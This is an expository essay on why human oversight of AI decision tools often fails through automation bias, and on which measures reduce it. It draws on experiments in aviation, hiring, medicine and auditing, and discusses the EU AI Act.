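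Fairness has competing definitions. Corrêa and colleagues distinguish individual fairness, which requires similar predictions for people with the same attributes, from group fairness, which requires proportionally similar outcomes for different groups. If a recruiter moves a woman up a shortlist because the tool has selected very few women, this corrects an error under the group standard but may create one under the individual standard. The AI Act's binding provisions never define fairness, so they don't settle which standard applies. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that for many oversight decisions it will be difficult, if not impossible, to identify the true, unbiased outcome.

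Auditors face the same difficulty when they assess a whole system. Euronews (2024) reports that the audit firm Dribia, which had access to official data from 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality in RisCanvi. But Dribia also found that the tool failed to identify inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend. An earlier analysis by Eticas was more critical, but one of RisCanvi's defenders objected that it used data from 2015, before the algorithm changed substantially. An official would have had trouble judging how far to trust a score for a 25-year-old.

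Officials also hear little from the people their mistakes affect. A patient with a wrong diagnosis often comes back with worse symptoms, and a pilot who follows a false alarm may personally be in danger. A recruiter usually hears nothing more from a rejected applicant. GISWatch and HIIG describe people in Poland who applied for help without knowing how the profiling worked and could not appeal to point out a mistake. In Spain, Eticas found that only 35% of women knew their VioGén score. A woman who does not know that the police consider her low-risk cannot tell them why they are wrong, even though she may know better than anyone what her husband has threatened to do.

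## Why human oversight fails when overseers defer

Overseers often let wrong outputs stand for reasons other than too much trust in the machine. They may have too much other work, or an override may take too long. Researchers have better evidence for some of these causes than for others, and overseers can do little about most of them.

### Attention under load

A busy person is likely to neglect a task that a computer already handles. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Complacency affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

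Parasuraman had earlier tested the effect of workload with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants supervised an automated routine that monitored a simulated aircraft's systems. They were very good at catching the routine's failures when that was their only task, but they caught far fewer when they also had to steer and manage fuel, unless the routine's reliability kept changing.

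Workload cannot fully explain automation bias, because the review by Lyell and Coiera also found it in people with a single task. But many overseers do have too many cases. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies government algorithms, told the Financial Times that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. He was commenting on Google's Gmail. The recruiter with four hours to review 300 applications has 48 seconds for each.

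### The effort of disagreeing

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. They saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly read from it, and had to say whether the figure was correct. They took about 48 seconds to check each figure. Some could reject a figure with one click, while the others also had to enter the right one.

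Participants who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, against 66% for those who only had to click, although the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to override (a change of criterion, in signal detection terms) without making them worse at spotting errors. That reluctance would still do harm wherever a missed error is much worse than a needless correction.

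The experiment varied how much effort it took to disagree, so it offers only indirect evidence about the effort of checking. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a mistake such as a swapped digit, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the reporting rules, because they had to understand the rules to spot the mistake.

The researchers offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but this had no clear effect. The bonus was small and most people had no chance of winning it, but they may also have already been trying as hard as they could. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts but also rejected more correct figures.

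### Rare errors

In the 1993 flight experiment, the routine's reliability either stayed constant or switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine caught far fewer failures than those with the changing one. Strictly, this shows an effect of consistency, since the constant routine was consistently poor for some participants. The result is nevertheless often taken as evidence that people stop checking reliable systems.

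Each correction also takes more time when errors are rare. If a recruiter needs five minutes to check a score properly, there is on average one error for every 50 minutes of checking when the tool is 90% accurate, and one for every 500 minutes when it is 99% accurate. If she recognises only 40% of the errors at 99% accuracy, she needs almost 21 hours of checking for each one she corrects. She also has more than a one-in-three chance of checking 100 scores without meeting an error.

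Sarah Sterz and colleagues point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it can be quite rational for people to neglect a system and turn to other tasks because it works well. They add that a long period without bad consequences may lead to "learned carelessness", a term from Parasuraman and Manzey.

A few correct outputs at the start are probably not enough to make overseers defer. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures correct for half their participants and wrong for the other half, and this made no meaningful difference to how people judged the remaining seven. But a task with ten tables could not have shown what happens after someone has seen thousands of correct outputs.

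### Learning from outcomes

An overseer who learns the outcome of each decision should be able to correct misplaced trust in the system. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors do this. The doctors imagined treating 60 patients with an invented disease. They saw an AI system's label for each patient, either highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. They then decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

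The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In one experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In another, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that worked | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
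| "Barely sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "barely sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both types | 50 | 0 |

By following the labels, the doctors made them seem accurate. With the working drug, they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of these would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. To test the labels, a doctor would have had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients, but the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

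This cannot explain the result for the useless drug, because those patients recovered equally often whatever the doctors did. The doctors still believed the labels and thought the drug worked.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and since nobody told them whether the AI was experimental, they probably assumed that someone had validated it. Most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. In a clinic, doctors would also know each patient's history, which might reveal a wrong label. Still, the doctors in the study rated the drug wrongly on evidence they had just seen.

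The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Feedback might help them less than they expect, because a recruiter who follows the tool's ranking can see how the people she hired perform but learns nothing about the candidates it ranked low.

### Blame for overriding and for complying

A recruiter who follows an AI system's ranking of candidates can point to it if the new employee turns out badly, but if she overrides it, the mistake is hers alone. If she fears blame, she may therefore follow the ranking despite her doubts. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a duty to report overrides could have the same effect, because an overseer may decide against an override she doubts she can explain well.

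This cause is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge, as jurors might, a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. That is unsurprising, since those who followed it also gave standard care. But when the AI had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection, which suggests that people gave doctors some credit simply for following the AI.

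These were lay people's opinions about imaginary cases. Nobody has shown how much the fear of such judgments changes what doctors or recruiters do.

Overseers' sense of responsibility may also matter, because a person who feels that the outcome does not depend on her has little reason to look closely. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants with a choice.

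### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the parts that they could not automate. The operator of an automated plant has to watch the system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for several years may be inexperienced by the time she has to take over. Handling a failure may also require more skill than normal operation.

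Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automated systems. Even a motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or by weighing more information, checking in real time that they are correct is what Bainbridge called an "impossible task". She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also expected the problem to grow, because later operators would not have learned by doing the work by hand, as the first generation had.

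*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) suggests that something similar can happen with AI. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI software to point out growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

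The study compared two periods, so other changes at the centres, such as busier schedules, could explain some or all of the drop. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something. The difference between a lost skill and this habit hardly matters to patients on a day when the software is not in use. The habit also matters for oversight, because a doctor who waits for marks will not find the growths that the software misses.

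### Who controls the causes

Sterz and colleagues sort the influences on oversight into the system's design, the individual and the working environment. The causes of deference can be sorted similarly, into those the designer controls, those the individual controls and those the employer controls. Under the Act, the designer is usually the provider, and the employer is the deployer.

| Cause | What the designer controls | What the employer controls | What the overseer controls |
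|---|---|---|---|
| Divided attention | What the screen makes prominent | Number of cases and other duties | Where to look first |
| Effort of disagreeing | Steps needed for an override | Reports and signatures | Whether to make the effort |
| Rare errors | How often the system is wrong | Which cases go to a person | Almost nothing |
| Misleading or missing outcomes | Whether the tool records results | Whether anyone follows up decisions, including rejections | Whether to ask |
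| Unequal blame | Very little | How managers treat a mistaken override | Very little |
| Loss of skill | How much of the task the tool takes over | Time to practise without the tool | Own practice, if there is time |

The overseer has the least control of anyone involved. The term "automation bias" can obscure this because it sounds like a flaw in someone's thinking, and Sterz and colleagues list it as an individual factor, next to exhaustion and motivation. But an overseer's exhaustion depends partly on her shifts, and her motivation partly on whether anyone responds when she reports a fault. Individuals do differ, as the sceptics among Beck and colleagues' participants showed, but the employer decides whether to give the job to a sceptic.

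The causes also affect each other. If the software company makes its ranking tool more accurate, errors become rarer. The employer may then save money by giving the recruiter twice as many applications, which leaves her less time for each CV and less practice in reading one properly. The remaining errors become harder to catch. The Act divides its duties between provider and deployer, and neither could prevent this alone.

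### The case for oversight, premise by premise

Policies that rely on human oversight seldom spell out why it should work. The argument needs four premises:

1. Overseers can detect the system's errors.
2. They are free to act on what they detect.
3. They have reason to act.
4. They improve the results when they do.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, restrict fully automated decisions, while others, such as a Canadian government directive, emphasise human discretion. Green found that the policies rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests that people cannot.

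Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has enough knowledge of the situation, the power to change the outcome, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Unlike Green, they treat failure as a sign that one of these conditions is missing, so it may be fixable.

The experiments mostly support Green on detection, but the results depend heavily on the type of error. In the emissions experiment, people caught most mistyped figures but missed most of those that broke the reporting rules. Sterz and colleagues also point out that an overseer may need to understand a system's input as well as its output, which Article 14(4) does not mention. For example, even an alert recruiter cannot detect an error if she sees a low score but not the misread date that caused it.

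An overseer can have an override button and still not be free to act. Sterz and colleagues call an action a "pseudo-option" if it only seems to influence the outcome. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. Time pressure can have the same effect if the overseer has only a fraction of a second to override. Sterz and colleagues also count it as a lack of self-control when watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's attention wanders, though they attribute this to the job.

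An overseer's reasons to act can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must both invite the strongest candidates and protect applicants from unfair treatment. If she can only correct an unfair ranking by inviting people who look weaker on paper, she has to neglect one of these duties. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make suitable intentions more likely, but that design may not stop an overseer with bad ones. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseeing university admissions who is attentive, free to act and has a reason to do so, but who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

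Overseers who override a system do not necessarily improve results. Green cites research showing that US judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In the federal supervision system, departures from risk levels did not improve predictions.

The conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* do not quite cover this. Sterz and colleagues define enough knowledge as what an overseer needs to achieve her objectives. By that definition, an overseer whose overrides do harm did not know enough, so she was not effective. The definition is consistent, but an employer could apply it only after measuring the results. Sterz and colleagues say their terms are deliberately vague because different settings call for different amounts of knowledge and power.

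The premises also depend on each other, so moderate weaknesses compound. Suppose an overseer notices 60% of errors, is free to act on 80% of those, chooses to act on 70% of the ones she is free to act on, and then finds the right answer 80% of the time. She corrects 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 27% of the errors. Training that raised her detection rate to 90% would bring this only to about 40%. An inspector who looked at each step separately might not notice how few errors are corrected.

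### The moral crumple zone

Green also objects that when people cannot catch a flawed algorithm's errors, their presence still makes the algorithm look acceptable and allows vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility for the harm. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are.

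Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how an overseer, as the person nearest the machine, can be blamed for a failure over which she had little control. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the overseer protects the technology and the company behind it.

Green gives the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after facial recognition software matched his picture to a shoplifter's. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had done poor work, but blaming them draws attention away from the decision to use the software.

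It is harder to assign blame for a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The operator behind the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) considered this the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

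The operator was at fault, but a person at fault can still be in a moral crumple zone if their share of the blame exceeds their share of the control. Uber had given one person a monotonous monitoring task of the kind Bainbridge thought nobody could do for long.

Sterz and colleagues hold a person morally responsible for an outcome only if she had the power to change it, knew enough about the situation and was in control of her actions. More than one party can meet these conditions. A recruiter who had 48 seconds per application and no access to the CVs would not be responsible for a missed error. Her employer probably would be, if it knew about the workload and could have reduced it.

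### Where people do catch errors

Some overseers do catch errors. Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a computer-generated risk score when they decided whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. The staff had the details of each report as well as the score.

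*Humanwashing* summarises Vaccaro and co-authors' review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them led to losses in tasks that required a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating something. It also led to losses where the AI outperformed people and gains where it did not.

This comparison is demanding because a doctor with AI may do better than she would alone and still do worse than the AI alone. In that case, the patient benefits from the software but not from her oversight. The pattern is also discouraging because, as AI systems improve, people will outperform them at fewer tasks.

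Deference is only one way for oversight to fail. The dermatologists who judged skin lesions and the Joint Research Centre's professionals mostly erred by ignoring advice that would have helped them. Anyone who assumed that overseers always defer might encourage them to override more, which would have made these people do worse. Beck and colleagues similarly found that a small obstacle to overriding let more errors through but also prevented needless corrections.

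Removing the human would end automation bias, but without the recruiter, nobody might notice that a new application form had caused errors in the ranking tool, or that an applicant's career gap had a good explanation. The employer would also have nobody with recent practice at the task if it had to switch the tool off. Studies that favour AI also provide little evidence of how it would perform without people. The Swedish screening trial, for example, did not test the AI without radiologists. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight before people have agreed on what would make it effective.

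### Evidence before deployment

Green wants to shift the main responsibility from the individual overseer to institutions, not to replace overseers with full automation. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could proceed only after democratic approval.

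Suppose a benefits office wants to use a fraud tool and have clerks check its scores. In a trial, the clerks decide 80% of cases correctly on their own and 88% with the tool, while the tool alone gets 90% right. The office could justify using the tool because it makes the clerks' decisions more accurate by eight percentage points. But the office could not claim that the clerks protect claimants from the tool's errors, because they introduce more errors than they correct. If it wanted to keep the clerks for another reason, such as listening to claimants' explanations, it would have to show that they had time to do that.

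Testing how often clerks correct an AI tool's errors is difficult when errors are rare. An office would need roughly 100 errors to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share that clerks correct. If the tool is 99% accurate, finding that many errors would take about 10,000 cases with a known right answer. The office could plant errors to save time, though these might not resemble real ones.

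A trial before deployment would also miss causes that take time to develop. Clerks in such a trial know that researchers are watching and have recently done the work by hand, so they are at their most alert and best practised. If the decline in Poland was a real loss of skill, it appeared within three months of the software's introduction. An agency would therefore have to repeat the trial after deployment and be prepared to withdraw the tool if the results had worsened.

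Waiting for evidence can also do harm. Human decisions about benefits or parole seldom have to pass any such test, and some are worse than those of a mediocre algorithm. If an agency spends two years gathering evidence, people continue to suffer from its old errors. Green would presumably answer that the agency chose to introduce the tool, so it should have to show that its safeguard works. That argument is more persuasive for a tool that can send someone to prison than for one that sorts letters.

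His proposal concerns governments, which answer to voters. A private employer that uses a ranking tool has no comparable public to consult, so someone else, such as a regulator or employee representatives, would have to review the evidence.

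## What reduces automation bias

An employer can try to reduce automation bias by training its overseers, holding them accountable, or changing how and when the software shows its output. Some of these measures have worked in experiments. Most take extra time, and several make people reject good advice along with bad.

### Warnings and training

The simplest measure is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl et al., 2023) tested this with participants who used an AI dashboard to preselect job applicants. Those who read about possible system errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly than those who received only general information. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this may be because careful people are better at both.

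Skitka compared different kinds of briefing in a follow-up to the 1999 flight experiment. 144 students flew the simulator, alone or in pairs, with an aid that again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and these students followed 3.84 wrong directives on average. A second group was told to verify every directive and followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group was given the same orders and also taught that people tend to over-rely on such aids and what omission and commission errors are. These students followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group.

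No briefing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A trained person can check a wrong directive but has no cue to check anything when the aid is silent. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, and this made no difference to either kind of error. Because the reminder appeared every time, it did not indicate which directive was wrong.

Written disclaimers have a similar weakness. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images with help from a language model. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, and others saw highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high. Both measures reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident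 after deciding poorly whether to rely on the model.

Longer training doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors either. The physicians in Pakistan still followed planted errors after a 20-hour course. Peh and colleagues point out that knowing language models make things up is different from catching a fabrication in one's own work under time pressure. Training could therefore let people experience failures instead of only describing them. In a small 2008 laboratory study of process control, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey included some wrong diagnoses from an automated aid in the training. Participants who had experienced these failures later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

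This kind of training costs more than a lecture, because someone has to collect realistic errors and replace them when the system changes. It could also cause algorithm aversion. A recruiter who sees ten bad scores in one morning of training may conclude that the tool is useless, so she also needs to see how often it is right.

### Accountability for accuracy

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions to someone. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability is one of the few measures that have reduced omission errors, perhaps because an accountable person has reason to watch the gauges even when the aid gives no alert.

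*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later experiment that supports the same conclusion. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless they were held accountable.

Professional airline pilots responded differently, showing no significant effect when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on them in a simulator. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter may be able to add little accountability. However, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that both students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. That finding does not show that an employer can create the feeling,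 because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

Telling people that they are responsible seems to do little to reduce automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues told one group of participants this, and that group did not check the dashboard's recommendations more than the group given general information. The message was only a sentence in the instructions, which is a much weaker measure than interviewing people about their decisions.

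Real accountability requires a manager to review a sample of decisions, and the recruiter should have to explain both her overrides and the errors she accepted. If she has to explain only her overrides, she can avoid the conversation by accepting every score, whereas having to explain only the errors gives her a reason to override whenever she has the slightest doubt.

### A judgment before the advice

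An overseer who forms a view before seeing the system's advice can compare the two. Doctors guard against hasty diagnoses in similar ways, using checklists and pauses in which they must rule out an alternative. Psychologists call these methods cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They recruited 199 people online and showed them photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In one forcing design, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another,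 they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but participants still did much worse than people with no AI on the meals the AI got wrong. Accuracy over all meals barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that these designs reduced reliance on correct predictions.

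Results did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex and gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others, so the designs might help least with the staff who most need them.

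Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not slow them down, perhaps because they spent little time reconsidering.

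In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 85% on average when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial tested how well physicians used mostly good advice and provides little evidence about what protects them from bad advice.

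In the trial's judgment-first group, physicians pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The chatbot had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced it anyway. A physician could then mistake the chatbot's agreement for independent confirmation. Software could avoid this by withholding the physician's answer until the chatbot has given its own.

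Judgment-first and similar designs do not always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, adds that these designs may sometimes make automation bias worse.

### Explanations and easier checking

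Designers often add explanations to help overseers notice faulty reasoning. But reading an explanation critically takes effort, and people may treat its presence as a sign of competence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises an experiment in which explanations from a language model made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

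*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* suggests that these results are mixed because people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

Suppose the ranking tool gives an applicant a low score with the explanation "weak match for the role". The recruiter can check this only by reading the whole CV, so the explanation saves her no time. If the explanation is instead "no forklift licence", with a link to the qualifications section, she can check it in seconds. Even then, she has checked only the licence. If the tool also failed to count five years of relevant experience, the explanation gives her no reason to look for it.

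Some tools present less processed information. Kupfer and colleagues varied how far their dashboard condensed the data about applicants, and participants who saw highly condensed data spent less time on that part of the dashboard. The researchers recommend less condensed data, which would mean more reading for a recruiter with 300 applications.

Another approach is to show more than one answer. For questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were correct, but by only 5.3 points where the model was wrong, a change that was not significant. People had mainly become better at accepting good answers, which improves accuracy but is not evidence of better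 oversight.

The researchers also split questions into smaller parts and had people answer the parts the model was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on some sets of questions but did not improve it on detecting deception. They suggest this was because the parts concerned the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

### The nudge trial

An overseer with little time would benefit most from knowing which outputs to check. The group that ran the Pakistan trial with ChatGPT-4o tested a cue for this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any options.

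The researchers randomly divided 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case.

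According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. GPT-5.1 also gave the recommendation, so only two of the three ratings came from a different model.

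Reviewers graded the answers much as in the ChatGPT-4o trial, again without knowing who was in which group. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be very small or quite large. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. If the nudge changed nothing in the three cases with sound advice, it added about 15 points in the three with planted errors. If it also made physicians doubt sound advice, it must have helped even more with the planted errors.

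The trial tested the accuracy notice and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The light seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure does not tell a physician which recommendations are bad. Errors are also rare, and if the light turns red for most of them but not for most sound recommendations, a physician can concentrate on a small group of cases in which errors are common.

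But the light is itself automated advice. A physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may have deferred to three models instead of one, without checking anything herself. She would score well as long as the light was right. A green light beside a wrong recommendation might make her more likely to accept the error than if she had seen no light.

The planted errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. ChatGPT did not make those errors, so GPT-5.1 and the other models could detect them. A model may well assign high confidence to a mistake it made itself, and other models may be prone to the same mistake. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence had a similar distribution for right and wrong answers.

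AI reviewers can also defer to other software. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in code using notes from an analysis program. False notes saying that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposed problem. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second was smaller and not significant. The models' weakness resembled that of the students in the flight simulator, who overlooked problems when the aid was silent.

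A hospital that wanted to use such a light would therefore have to test it on real errors and, in particular, count the wrong recommendations it marked green. It would also have to pay for three extra assessments of every recommendation, although these cost far less than a second doctor.

### A second person

Two recruiters who each catch 40% of a tool's errors would together catch 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) if they miss errors independently of each other. The AI Act relies on a second person in one area, requiring two people to confirm certain biometric identifications.

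Skitka's experiment with 144 students tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. The 48 pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than the 48 students who worked alone. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems that stood in for other duties. The researchers had told both that they were responsible for monitoring. The results also appeared in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). In a parallel NASA simulator study, professional pilots working in pairs still showed automation bias, but the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

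One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The students in a pair also watched the same screen and received the same messages from the aid, so they were likely to miss the same things, and the calculation that gives 64% does not apply to them.

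A second reviewer should be more useful if she works separately and sees neither the tool's score nor her colleague's decision. A disagreement between the two would then show that a case needs attention. This follows from the arithmetic, but the crew experiment did not test it. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures with a positive influence on reliance. But having a second reviewer read every file doubles the work, and an employer who bought the tool to save time may refuse to pay for it. Having her read a random tenth of the files would be cheaper and would still indicate how many errors the first reviewer accepts.

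### Planted test cases

A baggage screener may examine thousands of bags without finding a weapon. To keep screeners alert, many airports use software that inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. If the screener spots one, the software tells her it was a test; otherwise, it tells her what she missed.

An employer could do the same by adding invented applicants with wrong scores to the recruiter's list. If the tool is 99% accurate, 100 real scores contain about one error. Adding five planted errors would raise this to about six in 105, giving her more reason to look. She would also get prompt feedback, which recruiters otherwise rarely receive. Planting five errors a day would give the employer about 100 after a month, enough to roughly estimate the share she catches.

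The tests take working time, and the employer must make sure no invented applicant takes a real person's place on the shortlist. Staff may resent the tests if managers use the results mainly to punish. Peh and colleagues warn that a test item stops measuring what it should once people have shared it, so the employer would need a steady supply of new ones. They also note that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another, so a recruiter who catches every misread date may still miss a ranking that is unfair to women.

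A planted error also has to resemble a real one. A weapon planted by an airport looks much like any other, but a new version of a hiring tool may fail in ways nobody has thought to imitate. The case for using planted errors with AI advice therefore depends largely on the analogy with baggage screening. Employers would also have to plant some of the correct but surprising items that Peh and colleagues recommend.

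### Overcorrection

A measure against automation bias can make people reject too much good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, the AI was more accurate than the veterinary radiologists, but having them make their own judgment before seeing its assessment made them less willing to follow it, even when it was right. Showing them the assessment from the start did not help much either, because they then also followed the AI's mistakes.

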